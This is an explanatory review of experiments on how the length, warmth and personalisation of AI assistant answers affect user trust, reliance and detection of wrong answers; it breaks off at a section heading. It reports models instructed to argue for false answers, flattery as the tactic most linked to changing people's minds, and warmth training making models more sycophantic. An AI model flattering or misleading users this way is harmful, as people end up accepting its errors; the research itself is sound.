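# How Answer Length, Tone and Personalisation Affect Trust in AI Assistants and the Detection of Their Errors

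## What trust, reliance and error detection mean, and how they are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions using large language models, programs that have learned from very large collections of text how to continue whatever a user types. A likely-sounding continuation can still be false, and a false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The companies that build assistants decide how long the answers are, how friendly they sound and how much they draw on what the assistant knows about the user. Researchers have run experiments to test whether these decisions affect how much people trust an answer and how easily they notice when it is wrong.

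Warmth means friendly, empathetic or complimentary wording, though each study creates it differently. Contextualisation means framing an answer in terms of the user's job, studies or interests without changing its claims. For example, a landscape gardener might ask which South American country has the greatest variety of plants after Brazil, and the assistant might wrongly answer Venezuela instead of Colombia. A neutral version would name Venezuela in one plain sentence. A warm version might call the question amazing, name Venezuela with a few emojis and offer to explore the subject together. A contextualised version might explain Venezuela's plant life by comparing it with the planting plans the gardener draws up at work. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave participants this question and wrong answer in either a neutral or a warm version. *Personalized to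 Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested contextualisation, using an assistant that offered to explain things through the participant's own background.

The gardener receives the same false claim each time. The wording might change the gardener's opinion of the assistant, what the gardener does with the answer, or the chance that the gardener spots the mistake. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

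### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's view that an assistant is competent or well-meaning. Much of the later literature takes its definition from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which covered autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. They tie trust to situations in which a person has something to lose and cannot be sure of the outcome. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire.

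Reliance means acting on the assistant's answer. If the gardener prints "Venezuela" in a brochure, that is reliance, whatever the gardener thinks of the assistant. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give examples of the harm both can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

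Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, so a trust score cannot stand in for a measure of reliance. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it because they have no time to switch it on, have a heavy workload, or are confident in their own skill.

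Later evidence suggests that the link between trust and dependence is fairly weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of whether people who trusted automation more also depended on it more, and found a low average correlation. They also reviewed experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. In these, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

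Lower trust can also accompany higher reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly had less trust in the assistant's competence, yet were more likely to follow its advice. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported low trust in AI but high reliance on it. They had high trust in human experts, whom they rated as better sources of knowledge, but relied on them little because of social barriers. These findings compare different people or different kinds of source, so they don't show whether a friendlier tone or a longer answer would affect trust and reliance differently.

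Calibration is the match between users' confidence in answers and how often those answers are right. A user who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The experiments on answer length use a related quantity, the calibration gap, which compares readers' confidence in an answer with the model's own. A user can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to spot individual errors. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and a user feels 80% sure of every answer, the user's average confidence matches the assistant's accuracy, but the user is equally confident in the right and wrong answers. Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely trust follows differences in what a system can do.

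### Telling right answers from wrong ones

For single answers, researchers have borrowed signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, followed Langer and colleagues' approach to study how people take advice from AI. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, used related measures in a quiz with a polite or a neutral chatbot.

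The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that a user accepts. The false acceptance rate, F, which many papers call the false alarm rate, is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Both rates are needed because a user who accepts every answer has an H of 100% but also an F of 100%.

The theory supposes that every answer leaves the reader with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary, and they form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reader accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. Two quantities then describe the reader:

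d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations (a unit of spread) from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. About 16% lies below the point one standard deviation under the middle, so z(16%) is about −1.

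Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It measures how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily the user accepts answers in general. A d′ of 0 means the user cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the user tends to accept answers, right or wrong, and a positive c means the user tends to reject them.

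Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, to each of three users. User A accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. User B accepts 85% and 47%, and user C accepts 95% and 40%. For user A, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(70%) is 0.52, so d′ is 1.12 and c is −1.08. The values for users B and C are calculated the same way. User B's 47% of 20 wrong answers is 9.4, which is only possible as an average over many such sets.

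| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | d′ | c | Mistaken decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 14 | 1.12 | −1.08 | 18 |
| B | 68 | 9.4 | 1.11 | −0.48 | 21.4 |
| C | 76 | 8 | 1.90 | −0.70 | 12 |

Only user C has become better at detecting errors. User B accepts about nine errors where user A accepts 14, but also rejects 12 right answers where user A rejects four. The two have almost the same sensitivity, and the difference is that user B has become harder to convince.

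User B's caution may still be worthwhile. User B rejects 4.6 more wrong answers than user A, but also eight more right ones, so the caution is better overall if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times the harm of rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a drug dose, but less so for a film recommendation. The value of caution also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Berger and colleagues use a model to show that a greater readiness to take the AI's advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person.

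Papers define a hit differently. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same two formulas for people who check AI-assisted work, but defines a hit as an error the checker corrects and a false alarm as a true statement the checker changes. Reversing the definitions this way leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. Under this proposal, catching errors and leaving correct content alone are separate goals, and a checker must do both to count as skilled.

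F is hard to use when each participant sees few wrong answers. A participant in *The Decision to Verify* saw only three, so their F had to be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common remedy adds one half to the count and one to the total, which turns zero acceptances out of three into 12.5%. This makes the calculation possible, but three answers are still a poor basis for judging anyone, and researchers do better to pool many answers or many people.

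### Effects on the reader and effects on the model

The discussion so far has treated the assistant's answers as fixed and considered how readers judge them. But training a model to sound warmer, or letting it use stored information about a user, may also change the answers it gives, and more of them may be wrong.

Both routes lead to more accepted errors, and counting those errors does not show which route was responsible. Suppose a change of style does not affect the assistant's accuracy but raises user A's false acceptance rate from 70% to 80%. User A now accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 14. If the change instead makes the assistant get 30 answers in 100 wrong, and user A still accepts 70% of them, user A accepts 21. User A's d′ and c have not changed in this second case, so studying user A's psychology would not reveal the problem.

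How researchers prepare the answers determines whether an experiment can detect effects on the reader or on the model. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues first produced neutral answers, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect versions, and then had the warm chatbot rewrite them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the assistant drew on the same prepared arguments in every style. Both designs isolate the effect on the reader because the researchers settled the substance of the answers beforehand, so neither could show that warmth makes a model less accurate. Testing that requires experiments that change the model and then score its answers. *Personalized to Persuade* cites one by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to use warm language can lower their accuracy and make them more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter the user at the expense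 of accuracy.

An update to a commercial assistant may well change both how critically users judge its answers and how accurate those answers are. If a user accepts more wrong answers after the update, the user may have become less critical, or the model may have become less accurate.

### What common measures miss

Researchers often measure trust at the end of a study. In *Personalized to Persuade*, participants rated their trust after making their final decision. A link between trust and following the assistant could therefore mean that people followed it because they trusted it, or that they reported trust because they had just followed it. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that the link does not establish trust as the mechanism. *The Decision to Verify* also measured trust after the task, although the analysis treats the result as participants' baseline trust in chatbots. By then, participants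 had seen six answers, half of them wrong, and had been free to look them up. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used a better order. Users rated their trust after every problem, and the researchers compared each rating with the user's response to the next piece of advice.

Some studies measure intended reliance instead of behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) does this for decision support in industrial tasks. By Lee and See's reasoning, intention comes one step before action. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, records of real conversations show what users typed after a response, but little of what they believed or later decided.

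Where researchers do observe decisions, the choice of summary figure matters a good deal. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight the rate of agreement with the AI. Agreement is 90% for user A, 84% for user C and 77% for user B, even though user C is the better judge. User C ranks first on accuracy, but the order of the other two depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. With 80 right and 20 wrong, user A makes 82% of decisions correctly and user B 79%. If half of the answers are wrong, as in *The Decision to Verify*, user A falls to 62.5% and user B falls only to 69%, though neither has changed how they judge answers.

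A study that shows only wrong answers has a worse problem because it cannot measure underreliance. It would record acceptance rates of 70%, 47% and 40% for users A, B and C, so B and C would look similar. It would miss the 12 right answers that user B rejected. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. Some tasks have no right answer. Participants in *Personalized to Persuade* decided on a fictional flood-protection budget, so switching to the assistant's side counts as reliance but cannot count as overreliance.

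Even when measured properly, F includes both people whom the assistant misled and people who would have made the same mistake alone. To separate them, researchers ask people for a decision before showing them the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. Users who start out right and receive wrong advice either keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or follow the advice (overreliance). Users who start out wrong and receive right advice either follow it (correct AI reliance) or keep their wrong answer (incorrect self-reliance).

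The sign of c can depend on which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements and looked only at cases where person and AI had first disagreed. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right (H) and 20% of those where it was wrong (F), which gives a c of about +0.6, a clear reluctance to take advice. But disagreement arose in only about a third of all cases. If people who already agree with the AI never change their minds, the same figures imply that they ended up agreeing with roughly 82% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. Counted this way, c is about −0.5, which indicates a tendency to accept the AI's answers.

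In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants make a first decision in this way. The method suits a doctor who reads a scan before seeing a computer's verdict. It is less suited to the gardener, who asked about South American plants because no answer came to mind. Raees and Papangelis add that these measures were developed around tasks with one fixed answer to accept or reject, whereas an assistant's reply can run to several paragraphs that mix true and false statements. Recording only that the reader accepted such a reply may hide whether they believed the true statements and doubted the false ones, or the reverse.

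## How often people accept wrong answers

In recent experiments, the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accepted has ranged from under 10% to 100%. Much depends on how sure people were before they asked and whether they found out that the AI had been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested both factors with an adviser that was right every time, half the time or never.

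### Learning whom to trust

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were deliberately hard. Students who tried them in advance got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

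Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, an unhelpful adviser for the wrong answer in all four, and a mixed adviser for the right answer in two. Every adviser agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge an adviser by how often it took their side. The fifth conversation was the test, in which the adviser always disagreed and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

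The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to state falsehoods. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, and their wrong answers are mostly mistakes, so they could be either less or more persuasive. They might back down when a user objects, whereas the models in the experiments gave up in only 8% of conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer. But Jones and colleagues suggest that an AI might be more persuasive when it chooses its own position or is wrong by accident.

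In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. The test question was one they had been very unsure about (average confidence 21%). The helpful adviser changed their minds 95% of the time, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never saw the correct answers. The helpful, mixed and unhelpful advisers changed their minds 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so the unhelpful adviser was about as persuasive as the others despite having given four wrong answers in a row.

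Those tests mixed right and wrong advice, and the students had no strong belief to give up. The third experiment, with 420 students, tested each student on the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers decided at random who would see the correct answers along the way. For about half of the students, they also replaced the conversations with one-line hints that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how often students gave up their right answer for the adviser's wrong one.

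| Adviser's first four answers | Conversation, correct answers shown | Conversation, correct answers not shown | Hint, correct answers shown | Hint, correct answers not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount the unhelpful adviser. It persuaded them 21% of the time, which was not reliably higher than the roughly 3% the researchers expected from chance. Students who did not see the correct answers did not learn to discount a consistently wrong adviser. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one, a difference small enough to be chance.

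Students learned from the feedback which adviser to believe, but this also made them more likely to accept a wrong answer from it. Those who saw that the helpful adviser had been right four times followed it into a wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% of those who did not see this. This looks like a shift in response bias, although a test with only wrong answers cannot rule out a change in sensitivity as well. An assistant that is usually right resembles the helpful adviser more than the unhelpful one, so users who check its answers for a while and find them correct may become easier to mislead.

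In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before they knew anything about its record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose it when they see the AI fail. They found less evidence that trust grows with success, though in one comparison a helpful record raised the AI's persuasion rate from 74% to 90%.

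People's opinions of the adviser were often more discerning than their decisions. In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still switched to its answer 61% of the time. In the second, students who never saw the correct answers said that the unhelpful adviser was wrong more often than the helpful one, yet they followed both equally. From the questionnaires alone, these students would have seemed wary.

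People were less likely to abandon a right answer when they were more confident in it. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who had the right answer would switch to the AI's wrong one 82% of the time if they were 50% sure of their own, and 60% of the time if they were 90% sure. Confidence is still an unreliable defence, because when participants said they were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people less likely to switch, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

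### Human advisers, hints and flattery

Across the third experiment, conversations with the AI changed students' answers 42% of the time, and one-line hints changed them 17% of the time. If people simply deferred to anything an AI said, the hints should have worked as well as the conversations. On the researchers' main measure, a good or bad track record had about as large an effect for hints as for conversations, so conversation seems to have made the AI more persuasive without making people any better at learning from its record.

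The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online and gave some of them the adviser's role, with the same instructions as the AI. Another 263 people made the decisions, and all of them saw the correct answers after each conversation. Across the five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser was right or agreed with the participant from the start, so they don't measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

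The fifth conversation is a clearer test, because the adviser always disagreed and was right half the time. People accepted 78% of the AI's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. In signal detection terms, response bias (c) was −0.55 with the AI and close to zero with a human, so people were readier to accept the AI's answers. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.44 with the AI and 0.83 with a human, which suggests that people were also worse at spotting the AI's errors. The evidence for the difference in sensitivity is weak, because Jones and colleagues found that the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers did not differ reliably between the two kinds of adviser.

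The AI's advantage probably came from what it wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used far more mathematics. Human advisers also succeeded only 26% of the time when they had to defend a false answer they did not believe. Participants' belief that their adviser was an AI seems to have mattered less. Nobody told them what kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. These participants switched answers about as often as those who knew they were talking to a person.

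To find out which tactics worked, the researchers had another language model label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as mathematical argument, appeals to authority and flattery. Flattery was most strongly associated with changing people's minds, followed by misleading statements. When the AI disagreed with someone, its odds of changing their mind were about 1.6 times as high in conversations that contained flattery, and 1.8 times as high after adjusting for the other features. The AI was less likely to change someone's mind in conversations where it acknowledged their view with phrases like "I get why you'd think that".

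This does not establish that flattery persuades people, because an adviser might compliment someone who is already starting to agree. Jones and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the adviser's opening message and controlling for what the participant had written before it. The association became stronger, with odds about 2.5 times as high. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Flattery was also clearly not essential, since GPT-5 was the model that outdid the human advisers, and it used flattery in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

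### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in these experiments had to choose one of two answers, but outside the laboratory people can also say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI changes how often people say this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, nearly always got wrong.

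In the first experiment, 314 people answered questions either alone or with the option of asking the AI. Those answering alone said "I don't know" or left a blank for 36% of questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using wrong answers saved from the first. The figures were then 44% and 3%.

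The three larger experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. In experiment 2, participants also reported how confident they were. In experiment 3, they were reminded of the stakes at every question, and in experiment 4, they saw the AI's answer automatically.

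| Experiment (participants) | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 (812) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 (843) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (853) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

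People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The AI must therefore have replaced right answers that some of them would have given on their own, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

People with the AI were also more confident. In experiment 2, with no money at stake, people without the AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% right, while those with it were 76% confident and got 10% right. With money at stake, confidence was 38% without the AI and 74% with it.

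The payments made people more careful, but not careful enough to avoid losing money. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 3, people without the AI lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with it lost about six cents. Participants with money at stake consulted the AI less, for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's readiness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

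Marcoccia and colleagues chose the model and questions to produce errors, so the accuracy figures are poor evidence about assistants in general. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often answered the same questions correctly, though all failed on one about a character's car. Someone with a reliable assistant also has good reason to accept its answer instead of saying "I don't know". The researchers did not test whether people give up on "I don't know" as often when the AI is usually right, or whether they can tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one.

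### Combining rewards and feedback

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) offered participants both money, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, and the correct answers, as Jones and colleagues did. They used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes more thought. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had set up to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random.

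The first laboratory experiment included 359 people, 238 of whom had access to the assistant. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 46% of the problems. Those with access solved 71% when the assistant was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access also raised confidence from 65% to 77%, even though half of the available answers were wrong.

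In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Their sensitivity, which measures this ability, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the other group.

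These results may differ from those of Jones and colleagues because participants in that study could learn a simple rule. The helpful and unhelpful advisers had perfectly consistent records, so always believing or always ignoring the adviser would have worked in the first four conversations. Shaw and Nave varied the assistant's accuracy at random, so no such rule was available. Shaw and Nave's participants probably also worked harder on the problems themselves. On one question without the assistant, those with rewards and feedback were right 64% of the time and the others 42%. Everyone in the first group received both money and feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

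### Health advice and company chatbots

Little is at stake in film trivia and logic puzzles beyond a few cents. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) studied 61 community health workers in rural India, who support mothers and newborns and often have to wait for expert advice. Each worker looked at four pictures of chatbot conversations and said whether she would follow the advice. Half of the advice was wrong. Two questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and two concerned harder situations, such as a family that opposes a hospital birth.

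On routine questions, the workers said they would follow 85% of the right advice and 59% of the wrong advice. On harder questions, they said they would follow 62% of the wrong advice. They had an average of 15 years in the job, and the questions came from their own training material. But they were responding to a mock-up, so these figures measure intended reliance.

The way a chatbot worded its advice made a large difference to how often health workers accepted wrong answers. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote the same advice in four versions: a neutral one, one that reported what most local health workers do, one that described a fellow worker's experience, and one that cited the health department. On routine questions, the workers accepted 90% of the wrong advice when it described a fellow worker's experience and 9% when it cited the department. They also liked the fellow worker version best,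 choosing it in 53 of 61 comparisons, compared with 11 of 61 for the department version.

Those percentages come from very small groups and work out to 18 acceptances out of 20 for the fellow worker's voice and one out of 11 for the department's. The harder questions gave a similar result, 16 out of 16 against one out of 14, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear, because the voices differed both in tone and in the source they gave for the advice. Some workers said in interviews that the formal tone made them stop and compare the advice with what they knew. But the source may also have mattered, since a trained worker may know that the advice isn't in the department's guidelines but has little way of knowing what a colleague in another village did.

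Expertise can help people reject wrong answers, up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. As with the helpful adviser of Jones and colleagues, the errors came after a good early record, but this experiment had no comparison group without such a record.

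Researchers know less about chatbots that speak for an airline, a hospital or an employer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found few direct studies of such systems in real settings. Most of the experiments they reviewed recorded whether people relied on a wrong answer, but not whether they had doubted it or tried to check it. This matters because a company whose customers never suspect a mistake needs a different remedy from one whose customers have doubts but cannot easily check them.

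General warnings seem to do little. In one study in the review, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better in another study, which covered three kinds of task. In a third study, members of the public used leading language models to help work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. They did no better than people who used their usual resources, although the models did well when researchers tested them alone.

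Blanchard and colleagues also discuss a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. Although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, the customer had no reason to look for it. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the company responsible.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table below lists some of these false acceptance rates alongside one from the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Their mean is 49%, but that number does not describe any particular group of users.

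| Source | Wrong answers accepted | Cases counted | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | 20% | The person had first disagreed with the AI | 23% |
| Jones and colleagues, unhelpful adviser with feedback | 21% | The person was confident and right | 100% |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, routine questions | 59% | All advice shown | 50% |
| Jones and colleagues, AI in the fourth experiment | 63% | The person was confident and right | 10% or 50%, depending on the adviser's record |
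| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 80% | The person chose to consult the AI | 50% |

In the fourth row, the helpful adviser was wrong in one conversation in ten on average, and the mixed adviser in half.

Some of the differences between the rates come from how they are calculated. In the experiment by Shaw and Nave, people consulted the assistant on only 53% of the questions it was set to answer wrongly. They accepted the wrong answer in 80% of the cases where they consulted it, or 42% of all those questions. The rate from Berger and colleagues rises from 20% to about 55% if it includes people who agreed with the AI from the outset.

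Difficulty and prior knowledge also affect how often people accept wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' study, with feedback and a helpful record, the AI led people to a false answer 96% of the time when they were unsure and 67% of the time when they were almost certain of the right one. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that tempt people even without AI. Their participants got 54% of the problems wrong on their own, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer from the AI would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in right answers, from 46% to 32%, is therefore a better measure of the harm the AI did than the acceptance rate. Berger and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, include dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists judging images in their own field.

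The experiments also gave people different chances to discover an error. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser's rate would have been 48% instead of 21%. Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted consulting other sources, whereas participants in *The Decision to Verify* could search the web.

Finally, a false acceptance rate does not reflect how often the assistant is wrong. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and users accept 80% of its errors, they accept 4 wrong answers in every 100, compared with 20 in every 100 for users who accept 40% of the errors of an assistant that is wrong half the time. Comparing groups within one experiment avoids most of these problems, because both groups face similar questions and the same share of errors. The gap between 21% and 48% is therefore good evidence about feedback, even though neither figure is a typical rate.

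## Longer and shorter answers: experiments on length

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI wrote more than the human advisers and persuaded people more often, but its messages also differed in other ways. Showing readers the same answer at several lengths is a better test of length.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran such a test with 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants judged answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged trivia answers by GPT-4o mini. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain their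 wording was.

### Readers' confidence and the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

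They scored both kinds of confidence in two ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups judgements into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of judgements in band m and N is the total. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in each of another 40, of which 20 are right. The reader is overconfident by 30 percentage points in the first band and perfectly calibrated in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The calibration gap is the readers' ECE minus the model's.

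The other score, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the readers'. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, as in signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) is √2 × z(AUC). An AUC of 0.59 then corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.3, and an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.95.

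| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

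With default explanations, the discrimination gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.19 for GPT-4o mini. Each model's confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers were overconfident. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, although the model was somewhat underconfident about its trivia answers and readers still tended to overestimate them.

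The choice of questions probably inflated the readers' overconfidence. The researchers wanted to cover every level of model confidence, so they included unusually many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. Readers whose confidence matched its accuracy on the full set would have looked 22 points overconfident on the selection. The choice of questions matters less for AUC, which does not depend on the overall share of right answers.

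### Three lengths and three levels of certainty

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each response. In each version, the model said that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, then explained why at normal length, in as few words as possible, or not at all. The normal-length versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The versions without an explanation had about nine words. Different participants saw the same question in different versions.

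Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors of 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. The effect is therefore probably real, but these values don't measure its size.

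Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, equivalent to sensitivities of about 0.1 and 0.2. The Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference. Longer explanations therefore seem to have made readers more willing to believe an answer whether or not it was right. This is harmful when readers already overrate the assistant, as they did here, but could be useful if they underrate a good one.

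The participants may not have known enough to use the explanations. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were not reliably better at spotting errors. An expert might get more from a long explanation, but the experiment did not test this.

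The instructions about certainty may also have hidden some benefit of length. They did not depend on whether the answer was right, so the models sometimes had to express doubt about right answers and confidence in wrong ones. In one short explanation of a physics question about colliding carts, GPT-3.5 began by expressing doubt about its correct answer and ended by choosing a wrong one. Explanations like this would make answers harder to judge at any length. The long explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether padding alone would raise readers' confidence.

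### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

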